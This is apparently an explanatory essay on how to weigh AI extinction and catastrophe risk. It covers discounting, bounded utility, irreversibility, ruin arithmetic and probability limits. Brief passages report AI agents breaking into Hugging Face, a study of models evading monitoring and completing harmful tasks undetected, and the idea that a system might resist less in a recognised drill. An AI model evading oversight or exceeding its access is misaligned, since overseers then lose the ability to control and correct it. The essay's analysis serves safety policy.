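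| The same with η = 2 | 9 in a million | 2 in a million |

The budget rises because extinction now destroys more and the calculation leaves out the benefits of AI. If the benefits are included, a longer future increases both the possible loss and the possible gain. If AI only makes people richer and utility has an upper limit, the extra loss from extinction outweighs the extra gain, so society should accept less risk. If AI also makes people live longer, or if utility has no limit, the gains accumulate over the whole future and society should accept more risk. Concern for future generations can therefore justify either great caution or a reckless gamble, depending on what AI is expected to do for them.

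The results also depend on when extinction would happen. Growiec and Prettner calculate how long humanity would have to survive for a doomed but fast-growing world to be as good as a safe one with ordinary growth. With an η of 1 and 10% growth, the answer is 47 years at a discount rate of 5% and 489 years at 0.2%. Without discounting, no finite time is long enough, because the safe future then has infinite value.

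Leigh's lecture explains the ethical choice behind these numbers. On the total view, extinction is bad partly because it prevents worthwhile future lives. On a strict person-affecting view, people who never exist lose nothing, so only those already alive count. A high discount rate leads to much the same budget as the person-affecting view but is harder to defend. Leigh points out that at a rate of 5%, one life today is worth more than 8 billion lives in 500 years.

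### A paradox about tiny probabilities

If future lives count in full, the value at stake may be so large that even a tiny chance of saving it outweighs everything else. Capping the value prevents this, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that a cap creates other serious problems.

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years, and will almost certainly die that night.

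Beckstead and Thomas prove that anyone who ranks such prospects has to accept at least one of three unattractive positions:

- *Recklessness.* For any sure benefit, however good, an arbitrarily small chance of some larger benefit is better.
- *Timidity.* In some cases, no increase in the size of a benefit, however large, can make up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity.* A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

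Someone who is not timid will judge each of the devil's exchanges worthwhile, provided the prize grows enough each time. If "better than" is transitive, they must then judge the last ticket better than the first, which is recklessness.

The same choice arises for harms. A person who is timid about harms will sometimes refuse to exchange a risk of a catastrophe for a very slightly higher risk of a far smaller one.

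### Why a severity ceiling is timid

An AI severity scale with a top category gives every harm in that category the same severity, however much the harms differ in size. On the scale from the survey by Saeri and colleagues, ten million deaths and human extinction both count as level 5. If an assessor multiplies the level by the probability, a 1.0% chance of extinction scores 0.050 and a 1.1% chance of ten million deaths scores 0.055. Extinction ranks as the smaller risk, although it means 80 million expected deaths and the other risk means 110,000.

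A scale that rises smoothly towards its ceiling also has this problem, just as the logarithmic score for loss of control did when it was multiplied by probabilities.

A ceiling can also make it look prudent to gamble with extinction. Suppose an analyst counts deaths accurately up to 10 million and treats anything worse as 10 million. A policy that is certain to kill 6 million people then looks worse than a coin toss between no deaths and the death of everyone, because the coin toss averages only 5 million deaths under the cap. Beckstead and Thomas consider this risk-seeking among very bad outcomes a strong reason to reject timidity about harms, which they find even less plausible than timidity about benefits.

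Their definition applies only to harms that can grow without limit, and the number of people alive is limited. A ceiling at 8 billion deaths therefore reflects the size of the population, not a judgement that further deaths matter less. The trilemma becomes unavoidable once the analyst counts future lives or endless suffering. But a scale that stops at a million deaths has all the practical faults of timidity, and the size of the population doesn't justify its ceiling. Its designers could remove most of these faults by adding levels up to extinction.

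### The case for bounded utility

Some philosophers and economists accept a ceiling for reasons of principle. They hold that utility rises with the number of good lives but never passes a certain limit, so no prize is large enough to justify the devil's later exchanges. Unbounded utility also leads to contradictions when the usual axioms of rational choice cover gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, while the bounded theories that Beckstead and Thomas examine avoid them.

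The main problem with a bounded scale is that the value of an action can depend on unrelated events. If value has an upper limit and distant galaxies already contain enough flourishing life, the world may be so close to the limit that rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty hardly improves it. The equivalent problem for harms is at least as troubling. If past wars and famines had already brought the world close to the lower limit, another disaster would hardly make it worse.

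Bounded utility can still favor bets on remote possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians cannot quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If the official history is true, the world's value is already close to the upper bound, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. A benefit to a few people that arrives only if the conspiracy theory is true could then be the better choice, however unlikely the theory is.

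### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another defence leaves the stakes uncapped and treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and it matches common sense, since few people plan for one-in-a-billion accidents.

Ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is difficult to justify because an outcome's probability depends on how finely someone describes it. Suppose a regulator ignores anything less likely than 1 in 10,000, and a developer lists 100 separate ways its AI system could cause extinction, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000. The regulator would ignore every item on the list, although the total risk is about 0.5%.

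Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking a prospect's outcomes from worst to best and ignoring only the extreme ends, except to break ties. This stops people from hiding a risk by dividing it up, but a probability just below the threshold can still count for almost nothing while one just above it counts in full. Creating 10⁸⁰ good lives with the lower probability would then be no better than creating a single life with the higher one. The same jump would greatly affect safety policy, where nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe accurately enough to know which side of the threshold it falls on.

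### Accepting enormous stakes

The remaining defence is to maximise expected value even when the conclusions seem absurd. This position is respectable because saving twice as many lives does seem twice as good, and people have poor intuitions about very large numbers. Beckstead and Thomas take seriously the possibility that recklessness only seems absurd because nobody can really imagine such large payoffs.

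But it also leads to logical trouble. Consider a lottery with a 1/2 chance of 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on. Each prize is finite but adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A person who maximises expected value would trade any prize for a new ticket, and knows this before seeing the prize, yet could not say that the new ticket is better than the old one. Beckstead and Thomas show that similar lotteries exist for every reckless way of ranking prospects, not just for expected value.

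Reckless people will also tend to become obsessed with infinite value. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite benefit beats any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite benefit must too. A civilisation that followed this reasoning might spend nearly all its resources seeking infinite value and never build the excellent society it knew how to build.

Simply doubting that recklessness is correct may not be enough to avoid it. Suppose a person is unsure which of several theories of value is true and combines their utility functions into a weighted sum:

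u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

If one of the functions has no upper limit and gets a positive weight, the sum has no upper limit either, so the person's own preferences become reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that people can avoid this by following only the theory they find most likely, or by rejecting expected utility as a way of handling moral uncertainty. They treat the result as a challenge to standard views on moral uncertainty as much as an argument for recklessness.

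Giving up transitivity blocks the paradox, but the resulting preferences may not form a ranking, so it is of little use to anyone who has to set priorities. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) proposes instead that we stop using formal decision theory when the values are huge and it gives bad results. People have made decisions without it for most of history. This is sensible advice for a person in the devil thought experiment, but it is less helpful to a government, which would need to say when it stopped calculating and what it did instead.

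### When the probabilities are not tiny

These puzzles involve probabilities such as one in 10²¹, but many published estimates for AI are far higher. Besides the survey medians of 5% and 10%, Growiec and Prettner cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 10% for extinction from AI by 2100 and the average forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus, which was about 8% in February 2025. Forecasters there have little incentive to predict extinction, because they could not collect points for being right. Individual experts' estimates range from 0% to almost 100%, so none of these figures is well established, but a person need not be reckless to take a 5% risk seriously.

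If the risk of extinction is 5%, the case for action does not depend on a particular ceiling. That risk means 400 million expected deaths among people now alive. Even an analyst who capped the harm at ten million deaths would count 500,000 expected deaths, worth $5 trillion at $10 million each. The ceiling would still distort the choice between reducing this risk and reducing a smaller one, but the risk would not look negligible.

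Tiny probabilities come up again when someone asks how much a single decision changes the risk. Suppose a donor believes that a grant for safety research would lower the chance of extinction by one in a billion. If the donor counts only people now alive, the grant saves 8 lives in expectation, which is excellent value at $1 million and poor value at $1 billion. Counting future lives as well may make the grant worth almost any price. The choice of ceiling matters far more for decisions of this size than for a government considering the whole risk.

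## Treating irreversibility separately from severity

Assigning extinction a finite value makes it possible to calculate expected harm, but a single figure still combines how much people lose with whether they can get it back. A war that kills 80 million people is far worse, measured in deaths, than a bloodless and permanent takeover by AI systems. But the war's survivors can rebuild, while people who had permanently lost control could not correct that mistake or any later one.

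### Bostrom's grid

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal). A risk is endurable if people can recover from the harm or cope with it, and terminal if the harm kills them or irreversibly cripples their chance of living the life they want. He called a risk existential if it is both global and terminal.

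A Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years would be horrific, but Bostrom classes it as endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A similar regime that nobody could ever remove would be existential, even if it killed fewer people. His grid therefore puts permanent disempowerment in the same cell as extinction. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) apply the same distinction to AI. They call a risk catastrophic if it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and existential if humanity could never regain its full potential.

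The original grid treats permanence as part of intensity, so it has no natural place for a mild harm that lasts forever. It also doesn't distinguish between harms within the existential cell, much as a severity scale doesn't distinguish between harms in its top category. Bostrom later added scope levels for harms that reach future generations. IEET's *A New Typology of Risks* goes further and treats reach across space and reach across generations as separate dimensions. Ageing illustrates the difference, since it kills everyone in each generation but does not end humanity.

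Bostrom argues that people cannot manage existential risks by trial and error, because that method requires survivors who are still free to change what they do. Societies learned to handle fires, epidemics and reactor accidents partly by suffering them and then changing their habits.

### The value of waiting

Permanence matters partly because harm accumulates. At a discount rate of 2%, a harm that recurs every year forever counts 50 times as much as a single year of that harm. An analyst can include this effect in an ordinary severity estimate. But permanence also prevents people from acting on what they learn later, which affects when they should take a risk as well as how bad the risk is.

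Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed this second effect in 1974. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model. A planner decides in each of two periods whether to preserve a piece of land or develop it. Development is irreversible, and the planner learns the true value of preservation only at the start of the second period. Preserving the land at first lets the planner use that knowledge, which is worth:

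E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

The first term is the average result of choosing after learning the facts, and the second is the result of choosing beforehand. The difference is never negative, and it does not depend on the planner disliking risk. Environmental economists call this difference quasi-option value.

Suppose an AI deployment would earn 10 in each of two periods but has a 5% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 300. Suppose also that waiting one period would reveal whether the system is dangerous. The expected values are:

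deploy now = 20 − 0.05 × 300 = 5

wait, then deploy only if safe = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

deploy now, if people could stop the harm before it did damage = 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5

Waiting is better than deploying now by 4.5 if the harm is irreversible, but worse by 10 if people can stop it in time. Deploying now would still be better if the harm did some damage first, as long as people stopped it before the loss reached 200.

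A severity scale that scores the harm if nobody intervenes gives 300 in every case. Scoring the harm after people respond requires an assumption about how well they can respond. Either way, the assessor needs to state the assumption about reversibility, because the choice between deploying now and waiting depends on it.

The value of waiting is not always large. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but this effect mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. The rule that irreversibility favours caution also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods.

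### Whether waiting teaches anything

Fisher stresses that postponing a decision has value only if the planner learns something in the meantime. If the planner in the AI example learned nothing by waiting, deploying in the second period would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so the best choice would be to deploy at once. Imperfect learning may be enough to justify waiting. When tests during the wait never raise a false alarm, waiting is the better choice if they detect a dangerous system at least about 69% of the time.

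Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, build a model in which time alone brings knowledge. A new technology raises economic growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some industries that have adopted the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming:

odds of disaster after t years = initial odds × e^(−λt)

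λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is going to happen at all. In the example, λ is 5% and the initial probability that the disaster will ever happen is 20%, which falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40. Half of the industries using the technology would be unable to give it up. The best policy starts with the least dangerous industries and reaches full adoption in about 40 years if the technology grows by 2.6% a year. If it grows by 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years, because in the model a more capable technology does more damage. When damages are small compared with output, faster growth speeds up adoption instead.

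Private firms in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest barring the technology from the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen. Their calculation also limits damages to between one and five times an industry's output, so it supports caution about very costly disasters but doesn't show what people should do about unbounded ones.

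Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, objects that people discover some harms only by using the technology. A laboratory test might show that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but probably not how a generation of students changes its study habits. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy that adopts AI in the first period.

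Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 per period and, if it is harmful, damage of 30 per period. Without learning or discounting, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 33%. If adoption is reversible and reveals whether the AI is harmful, the limit rises to 50%, because a harmful AI causes damage for only one period. Learning through use therefore favours faster adoption.

If adoption is irreversible, the knowledge that early use brings is worth:

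μ × x × (1 − x) × (d − b)

Here μ is the probability of harm, x is the share adopted at first, d is the damage and b is the benefit. This value is zero if nobody adopts, since nobody learns anything, and zero if everyone adopts, since the knowledge comes too late. A partial rollout is often best. With a 25% probability of harm, a planner who would otherwise adopt AI everywhere should start with 75% of the economy. With a 35% probability, a planner who would otherwise refuse it should start with about 46%. (These figures follow from Gans's objective function. The January 2024 manuscript prints slightly different formulas for the limit and the best share.)

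Gans has the better argument for harms that grow with use and that people can observe while they are still limited. Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say that early adoption might help people learn, and leave the study of such experiments to future work. But a partial rollout is safe only if less use means less harm. In the case of loss of control, one system that people could not stop might do as much damage as thousands, so trying the technology in a tenth of the economy would not reduce the worst case to a tenth. Gans mostly has more familiar harms in mind, such as job losses and misinformation.

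Research on stronger models is another way to learn. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) asks whether a pause for safety research should come early or late. An early pause protects more of the later development, but a late one may be more productive because researchers can study more capable models. Knowledge may also become outdated:

share of knowledge still useful = e^(−d × capability gain)

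In this formula, d measures how quickly safety findings lose relevance. If findings keep half their value after one unit of capability gain, they keep a quarter after two. In the model, pausing early is best if findings stay fully relevant and research is equally productive throughout. The case for an early pause depends heavily on whether lessons from today's models apply to their successors, which is an empirical question.

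### Repeated chances of ruin

Even a good single bet can be a bad habit if losing ends the game. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that small risks of total failure accumulate to certain irreversible harm when people keep taking them. If each release of an AI model carries an independent 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving n releases is:

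0.99ⁿ

For 70 releases, that is about 49%. To keep the total risk of ruin over those releases to 1%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 7,000.

If each of 70 releases carries a 1% risk of a recoverable accident, the average number of accidents is 0.7, and people can compare the harm with the benefits of all 70 releases. Ruin also destroys the benefits of every release that would have followed, so an assessor who rates each release separately will miss much of what is at stake.

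The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction from continued AI development. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) warns against allowing that much risk for every new model, because humanity would more likely than not be extinct after a few dozen releases (35 if the risks are independent).

The total risk depends heavily on whether the risks from each release are independent. If there is instead a 1% chance that all such models are fatal and a 99% chance that all are safe, the total risk over 70 releases is still 1%, and surviving the first release means the rest are safe too. The risk could also fall as safety methods improve. If it started at 1% and halved with each release, humanity would have about a 98% chance of surviving all of them. But AI models become more capable over time, so surviving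 past releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, and the risk per release could just as easily rise.

Taleb and colleagues reserve their principle for actions suspected of risking severe harm to the public at large, which they would prohibit unless scientists are nearly certain they are safe. This avoids forbidding everything, but leaves the decision to whoever classifies the risks. They consider genetically modified organisms a threat of global ruin and nuclear energy a more limited threat. Weitzman, who took heavy tails just as seriously, thought evolution had already provided reassuring evidence about modified crops. The mathematics of ruin cannot settle this disagreement, because it applies only once someone has decided that ruin is possible.

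### Precaution when inaction is also risky

Lawyers face the same problem in classifying harms as "irreversible", a word that appears in some versions of the precautionary principle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in one direction. A law that demanded caution about every irreversible act would forbid cutting down even one tree.

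Sunstein has also proposed a narrower principle for catastrophic harm. He argues that regulators should consider the full expected harm of a catastrophe even if it is unlikely, and should take some extra precautions against the worst case when they cannot estimate its probability. They should also consider the cost of these precautions and any new dangers the precautions create.

A stricter rule, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein would use it only when people cannot assign probabilities, when one option's worst outcome is far worse than the other's, and when avoiding that outcome does not require giving up too much. The AI example shows why these conditions are needed. If the chance of losing 300 were one in a million, deploying now would be worth almost 20 and waiting almost 10. Maximin would still mean waiting, because the rule does not use probabilities.

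Maximin also cannot rank two options if both could end in extinction. Aaronson defends his 2% by arguing that humanity faces other threats to its survival and that AI might help remove them. In the worked example, deploying now becomes the better choice again if waiting carries more than a 1.5% chance of an equally large loss (4.5 ÷ 300). Climate policy involves a similar conflict. The OECD notes that a government that acts early may spend money it cannot recover, while one that waits may allow warming it cannot undo.

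One developer's delay may also fail to delay anyone else. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models when to release AI systems whose weights anyone can download, and it counts the harm that builds up before release as well as after. Publishing weights is hard to reverse, since a developer cannot recall every copy.

This objection is a good reason to assess the risks of waiting as carefully as those of deployment, but not to assume that they cancel out. Someone who argues that delay could be fatal needs to name the threat, estimate how much AI would reduce it, and explain why a somewhat later and safer system would arrive too late. Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers to show before deployment that the risk is small.

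### Recording reversibility

A framework could rate each risk's reversibility separately from its severity. Stix and colleagues planned something similar with their persistence axis, but had to use the same dollar figures for both axes. An assessor can avoid that by asking what recovery would take instead of what the damage would cost.

*Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* suggests asking whether the effects would fade if people stopped causing them, and whether people could actively undo them. The post treats reversibility as a matter of degree. The table gives an invented scale on that basis, with a matching deployment rule.

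| Reversibility | Example | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Effects fade, or people can undo them quickly | A faulty model that its developer can withdraw | Monitoring and a way to withdraw it |
| People can undo them only over years or at ruinous cost | A rogue system on which hospitals and banks depend | A tested replacement for the system |
| Nobody knows whether people can undo them | An agent able to copy itself to outside computers | The same as for irreversible effects, until there is evidence |
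| No way back | Permanent disempowerment | Strong evidence that it will not happen |

Multiplying an irreversibility rating by severity would recreate the problems of a risk matrix. The rating is more useful for deciding when developers need evidence about a harm. They can learn about reversible harms partly through use, as Gans recommends, but they need evidence about irreversible harms in advance.

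Whether people can regain control of an AI system and whether they can undo the damage it caused also need separate answers. People might shut down a system within an hour and still be unable to make the medical records it published private again. When people stopped the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reversed a loss of control in the broader sense of the term. That success is weak evidence that they could stop a more capable system that was better at hiding or had spread further.

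### What evidence could show in advance

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, explain that such evidence is hard to get because people can fully observe a loss of control only after it has happened, when it may be too late to intervene. The team therefore measured warning signs in 13 AI models, covering their motives, dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitoring. The combined score correlated strongly (0.84) with how often the models completed harmful tasks undetected in contained simulations.

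That is encouraging evidence that developers can identify the riskier models early. But it doesn't cover recovery, because another AI model checked each attempt only after it was over, and nobody tried to regain control halfway through or repair the simulated damage.

Tests of reversibility would have to do exactly that. A developer could let an agent misbehave in a sealed copy of a real network and measure how long staff take to notice, stop it and restore the network. A hospital could switch off its AI systems for a day to find out whether it can still treat patients. A harm is preventable in practice only if:

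time to notice + time to stop < time until the damage becomes permanent

Drills can measure both times on the left, though a system that recognises a drill might resist less than it would in a real incident. The time on the right is harder to estimate. It may be seconds for a stolen file and decades for a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems, with no obvious moment when people lose the ability to turn back. A failed drill is strong evidence that people could not reverse a harm, but a successful one is evidence only that they could do so for that system, at that capability level and with that much warning. Developers would therefore need to repeat the drill as their models improve.

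## Setting limits on probability instead of scoring severity

Developers who need advance evidence about an irreversible harm also need to know how unlikely it must be before they can go ahead. Regulators of chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft have set such limits for decades. They choose an event and set a maximum frequency for it, so they do not have to decide how bad the worst possible event would be.

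### A limit that tightens as the harm grows

Safety engineers often draw an exceedance curve for a dangerous site. For each number of deaths N, the curve gives F, the expected yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same graph and approve a site only if its curve stays below the line at every N.

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 policy document by the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), provides one point on such a line. It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people be considered intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE based the criterion on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements.

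HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a document for inspectors of chemical sites that HSE has since withdrawn, assumes that this point lies on a line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. An accident that kills ten times as many people must then be ten times rarer:

F(N) = (50 × 1/5,000) / N = 0.01/N

Extending this line to the death of everyone alive goes far beyond its intended use. HSE applies the criterion directly only to major industrial installations and doubts that it suits even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. But the extension shows how a limit line would work for a harm with no agreed maximum. The limit for an event that kills 8 billion people would be 1.25 × 10⁻¹² times a year, or once in 800 billion years.

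A site exactly on the line has the following expected deaths a year from accidents that kill between a and b people:

∫ₐᵇ N × (0.01/N²) dN = 0.01 × ln(b/a)

If b is ten times a, the result is 0.023 deaths a year. Each further tenfold widening of the range adds the same amount, so the total grows without limit. A power law with a tail index of 1 behaves this way.

The total grows very slowly. It is about 0.23 deaths a year when the line runs from one death to 8 billion, and would be 0.37 if an analyst also counted future lives and extended the line to 10¹⁶ deaths. Whether a site passes does not depend on the total, so a regulator can apply the line without agreeing on a ceiling.

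A steeper line makes the total expected deaths level off. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the general form as C/N^α, where C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. With an α of 2, an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times rarer. The usual reason for choosing a steeper line is that the public objects more to 1,000 deaths in one explosion than to 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. The table compares the two slopes, with both lines starting at HSE's point. The expected deaths in each row include only accidents that kill at least 50 people but fewer than the number in that row.

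| Deaths | Allowed frequency a year, slope −1 | Expected deaths a year | Allowed frequency a year, slope −2 | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 0 | 1 in 5,000 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1 in 500,000 | 0.046 | 1 in 50 million | 0.0198 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 0.099 | 1 in 2 trillion | 0.0200 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.189 | about 1 in 10²⁰ | 0.0200 |

With the steeper line, accidents that kill more than 5,000 people add almost nothing to the total. But this requires a probability of extinction so low that nobody could check it.

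### Where limit lines go wrong

A limit line can reveal a heavy tail that a minimum-harm threshold would miss. For example, a technology might cause accidents with at least 50 deaths a hundred times less often than a line with a slope of −1 allows, but have a tail index of 0.6, close to Cirillo and Taleb's estimates for wars and epidemics. Its curve would fall more slowly than the line and cross it at 5 million deaths, so the technology would exceed the limit for larger disasters.

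Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that such lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions. Suppose a refinery's only possible accident would kill 100 people and has a yearly probability of 1.1 in 10,000. If the line allows 1 in 10,000, the refinery fails, although its expected deaths are only 0.011 a year. A chemical works whose curve runs just below the line up to 1,000 deaths passes, although its expected deaths are nearly seven times as high. The result can also depend on how a company divides its business. Two plants that each have a 0.9-in-10,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people pass separately but fail when assessed as a single site.

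Evans and Verlander would instead minimise the average harm from accidents. This is good advice for a chemical works, because the number of people nearby limits the damage. If the harm is unbounded, however, the average again depends on the ceiling chosen for it.

The withdrawn HSE guidance shows how easily a ceiling on deaths can enter a risk calculation. It tells inspectors to rely mainly on expected deaths, because research had questioned giving large accidents extra weight, and it sets the boundary of the worst region at 75,000. If the unit is deaths per million years, that equals 0.075 deaths a year. This is the total under the line if the line stops at 1,000 deaths, so whoever calculated the figure apparently had to choose a ceiling.

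Using a limit line for AI would raise further problems. An analyst would have to estimate how often accidents of each size would happen for a technology with no record of catastrophes. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, so permanent disempowerment might not appear on the graph. HSE's criterion applies to each site separately, which is reasonable when each site endangers different people. If ten AI developers each took the maximum allowed risk of extinction, they would together impose up to ten times that risk on the same 8 billion people.

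### A probability limit on a named outcome

A regulator can also name one outcome and limit its probability. Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* that American nuclear operators have to show that the chance per reactor-year is below 1 in 10,000 for damage to a reactor core and below 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity. Neither limit is stated in terms of deaths. A fleet of 100 reactors that only just met the core-damage limit would average one damaged core per century.

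Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose a similar approach for AI, in which each developer starts from a risk tolerance (their term for a risk threshold). Ideally, the tolerance would limit both the probability and the size of a harm, for example, to less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year. If the harm is hard to measure, the developer would describe a scenario in words and put a number only on its probability. Their example is a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

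A limit on the probability of a described outcome can cover permanent disempowerment, because the description needs no maximum severity. But the probability means little unless the description makes clear the least severe event that counts. A limit of 10% a year may be strict if "damage critical infrastructure" includes an hour's power cut in one town, but it is alarmingly high if the phrase means only a national blackout that lasts for months.

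A developer cannot directly measure the yearly probability of a catastrophe, so Campos and colleagues translate the tolerance into two measurable indicators. A key risk indicator is a sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a sign that safeguards work, such as the share of attacks they stop. If a model reaches the risk threshold, its safeguards must reach the matching control threshold.

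A simplified calculation shows how the thresholds depend on each other. Let T be the tolerance, p the yearly probability of the outcome if a model at the risk threshold had no safeguards, and s the share of that risk that safeguards remove:

p × (1 − s) ≤ T, so s ≥ 1 − T/p

If T is 1 in 10,000 and p is 1 in 100, the safeguards must remove at least 99% of the risk. If the best available safeguards remove only 90%, p can be no higher than 1 in 1,000, and the developer has to set the risk threshold at a lower capability level. Campos and colleagues note that few safeguards exist against the most serious AI risks, so developers mostly have to limit capability. A developer that cannot reach the required level of control would have to pause development.

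The value of p has to come from a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model's abilities could lead to the harm. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts which hacking tasks an AI model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large American company by ten percentage points. Those tasks are then used to test the model.

This gives a test score a real-world meaning, which ordinary benchmarks lack, but the result is only as good as the experts' judgement. The control indicator can also mislead. A filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests may not remove 99% of the risk, because someone who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through.

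### How low the limit should be

Campos and colleagues found no AI developer that had set a risk tolerance of this kind. Even researchers who recommend numerical limits often leave the numbers blank. For example, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) suggests a threshold for models that speed up AI research by y% and raise the likelihood of loss of control by z%.

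Regulators in other industries have set their limits in three main ways, according to Koessler and colleagues. Some look at the risks people accept in daily life, and a few weigh costs against benefits, but most seem to copy other regulators. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year.

Cost-benefit analysis may suit AI better than copying risk limits from other industries, since few technologies promise comparable benefits. But the benefits of AI are hard to measure. Shipping regulators borrowed aviation's acceptable ratio of deaths to benefits, using company revenue to measure the benefits. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss much of the value of AI, such as fundamental scientific advances.

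Another possible starting point is HSE's limit on the risk to each individual. HSE considers a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 unacceptable for members of the public who bear it "in the wider interest of society". It treats a yearly risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Extinction would kill everyone, so the 1 in 10,000 limit applies to it without any severity score. A 1% risk of extinction spread over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times that limit.

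The table compares four limits as they would apply to human extinction. Only Aaronson and Jones had AI in mind.

| Origin of the limit | Highest acceptable probability | Reason for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's model, with 10% growth and an η of 2 | 4.9%, once | The value of higher consumption |
| Scott Aaronson's personal limit | 2% in total | AI might remove other threats to humanity |
| HSE's limit for individuals | 1 in 10,000 a year | International agreements on hazards that are hard to control |
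| HSE's criterion for 50 deaths, extended with a slope of −1 | 1 in 800 billion a year | The risk that ministers tolerated at Canvey Island |

Spread over 20 years, Aaronson's 2% is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 800 million times the limit set by the extended line. Much of the gap arises because Aaronson and Jones accept a substantial risk in return for the large benefits they expect from AI, whereas the extended line takes no account of benefits a technology might offer beyond those of a chemical site.

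HSE's individual limit needs the least adaptation to cover AI, because HSE designed it for risks that other people impose on the public. However, the limit is the same whether a factory endangers one neighbour or an AI system endangers everyone, so it is best treated as an upper limit, with extinction risk kept well below it. HSE also believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood". Nobody could apply that principle consistently to AI if refusing to develop AI also carried some risk of extinction.

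A limit can apply to the total probability of an outcome or to the increase that a new model causes. Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to limit the increase for dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, but warn that the baseline is unclear. If companies include the expected risk from their rivals' models in the baseline, each can behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, adds that a moving baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If each release is allowed to add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a catastrophe, 20 releases can add two percentage points without any of them breaking the limit. A limit on total risk is safer for irreversible harms.

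### Capability thresholds as stand-ins

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A developer would decide how much risk is acceptable, then build risk models to find the level of capability at which the estimated risk exceeds that limit. It would base everyday decisions mainly on this capability threshold, because testing what a model can do is much more reliable than estimating how much harm it will cause.

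Starting from risk helps a developer treat different dangers consistently. Without a common measure, the developer might stop a model that adds a small risk of a cyberattack but release one that adds a larger risk of a pandemic. Setting a limit in advance also makes it harder to decide that a model's risk is acceptable once the model is ready for sale. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and focused less on how likely that harm was. Considering likelihood might relax some thresholds, for instance if criminals have no access to the model.

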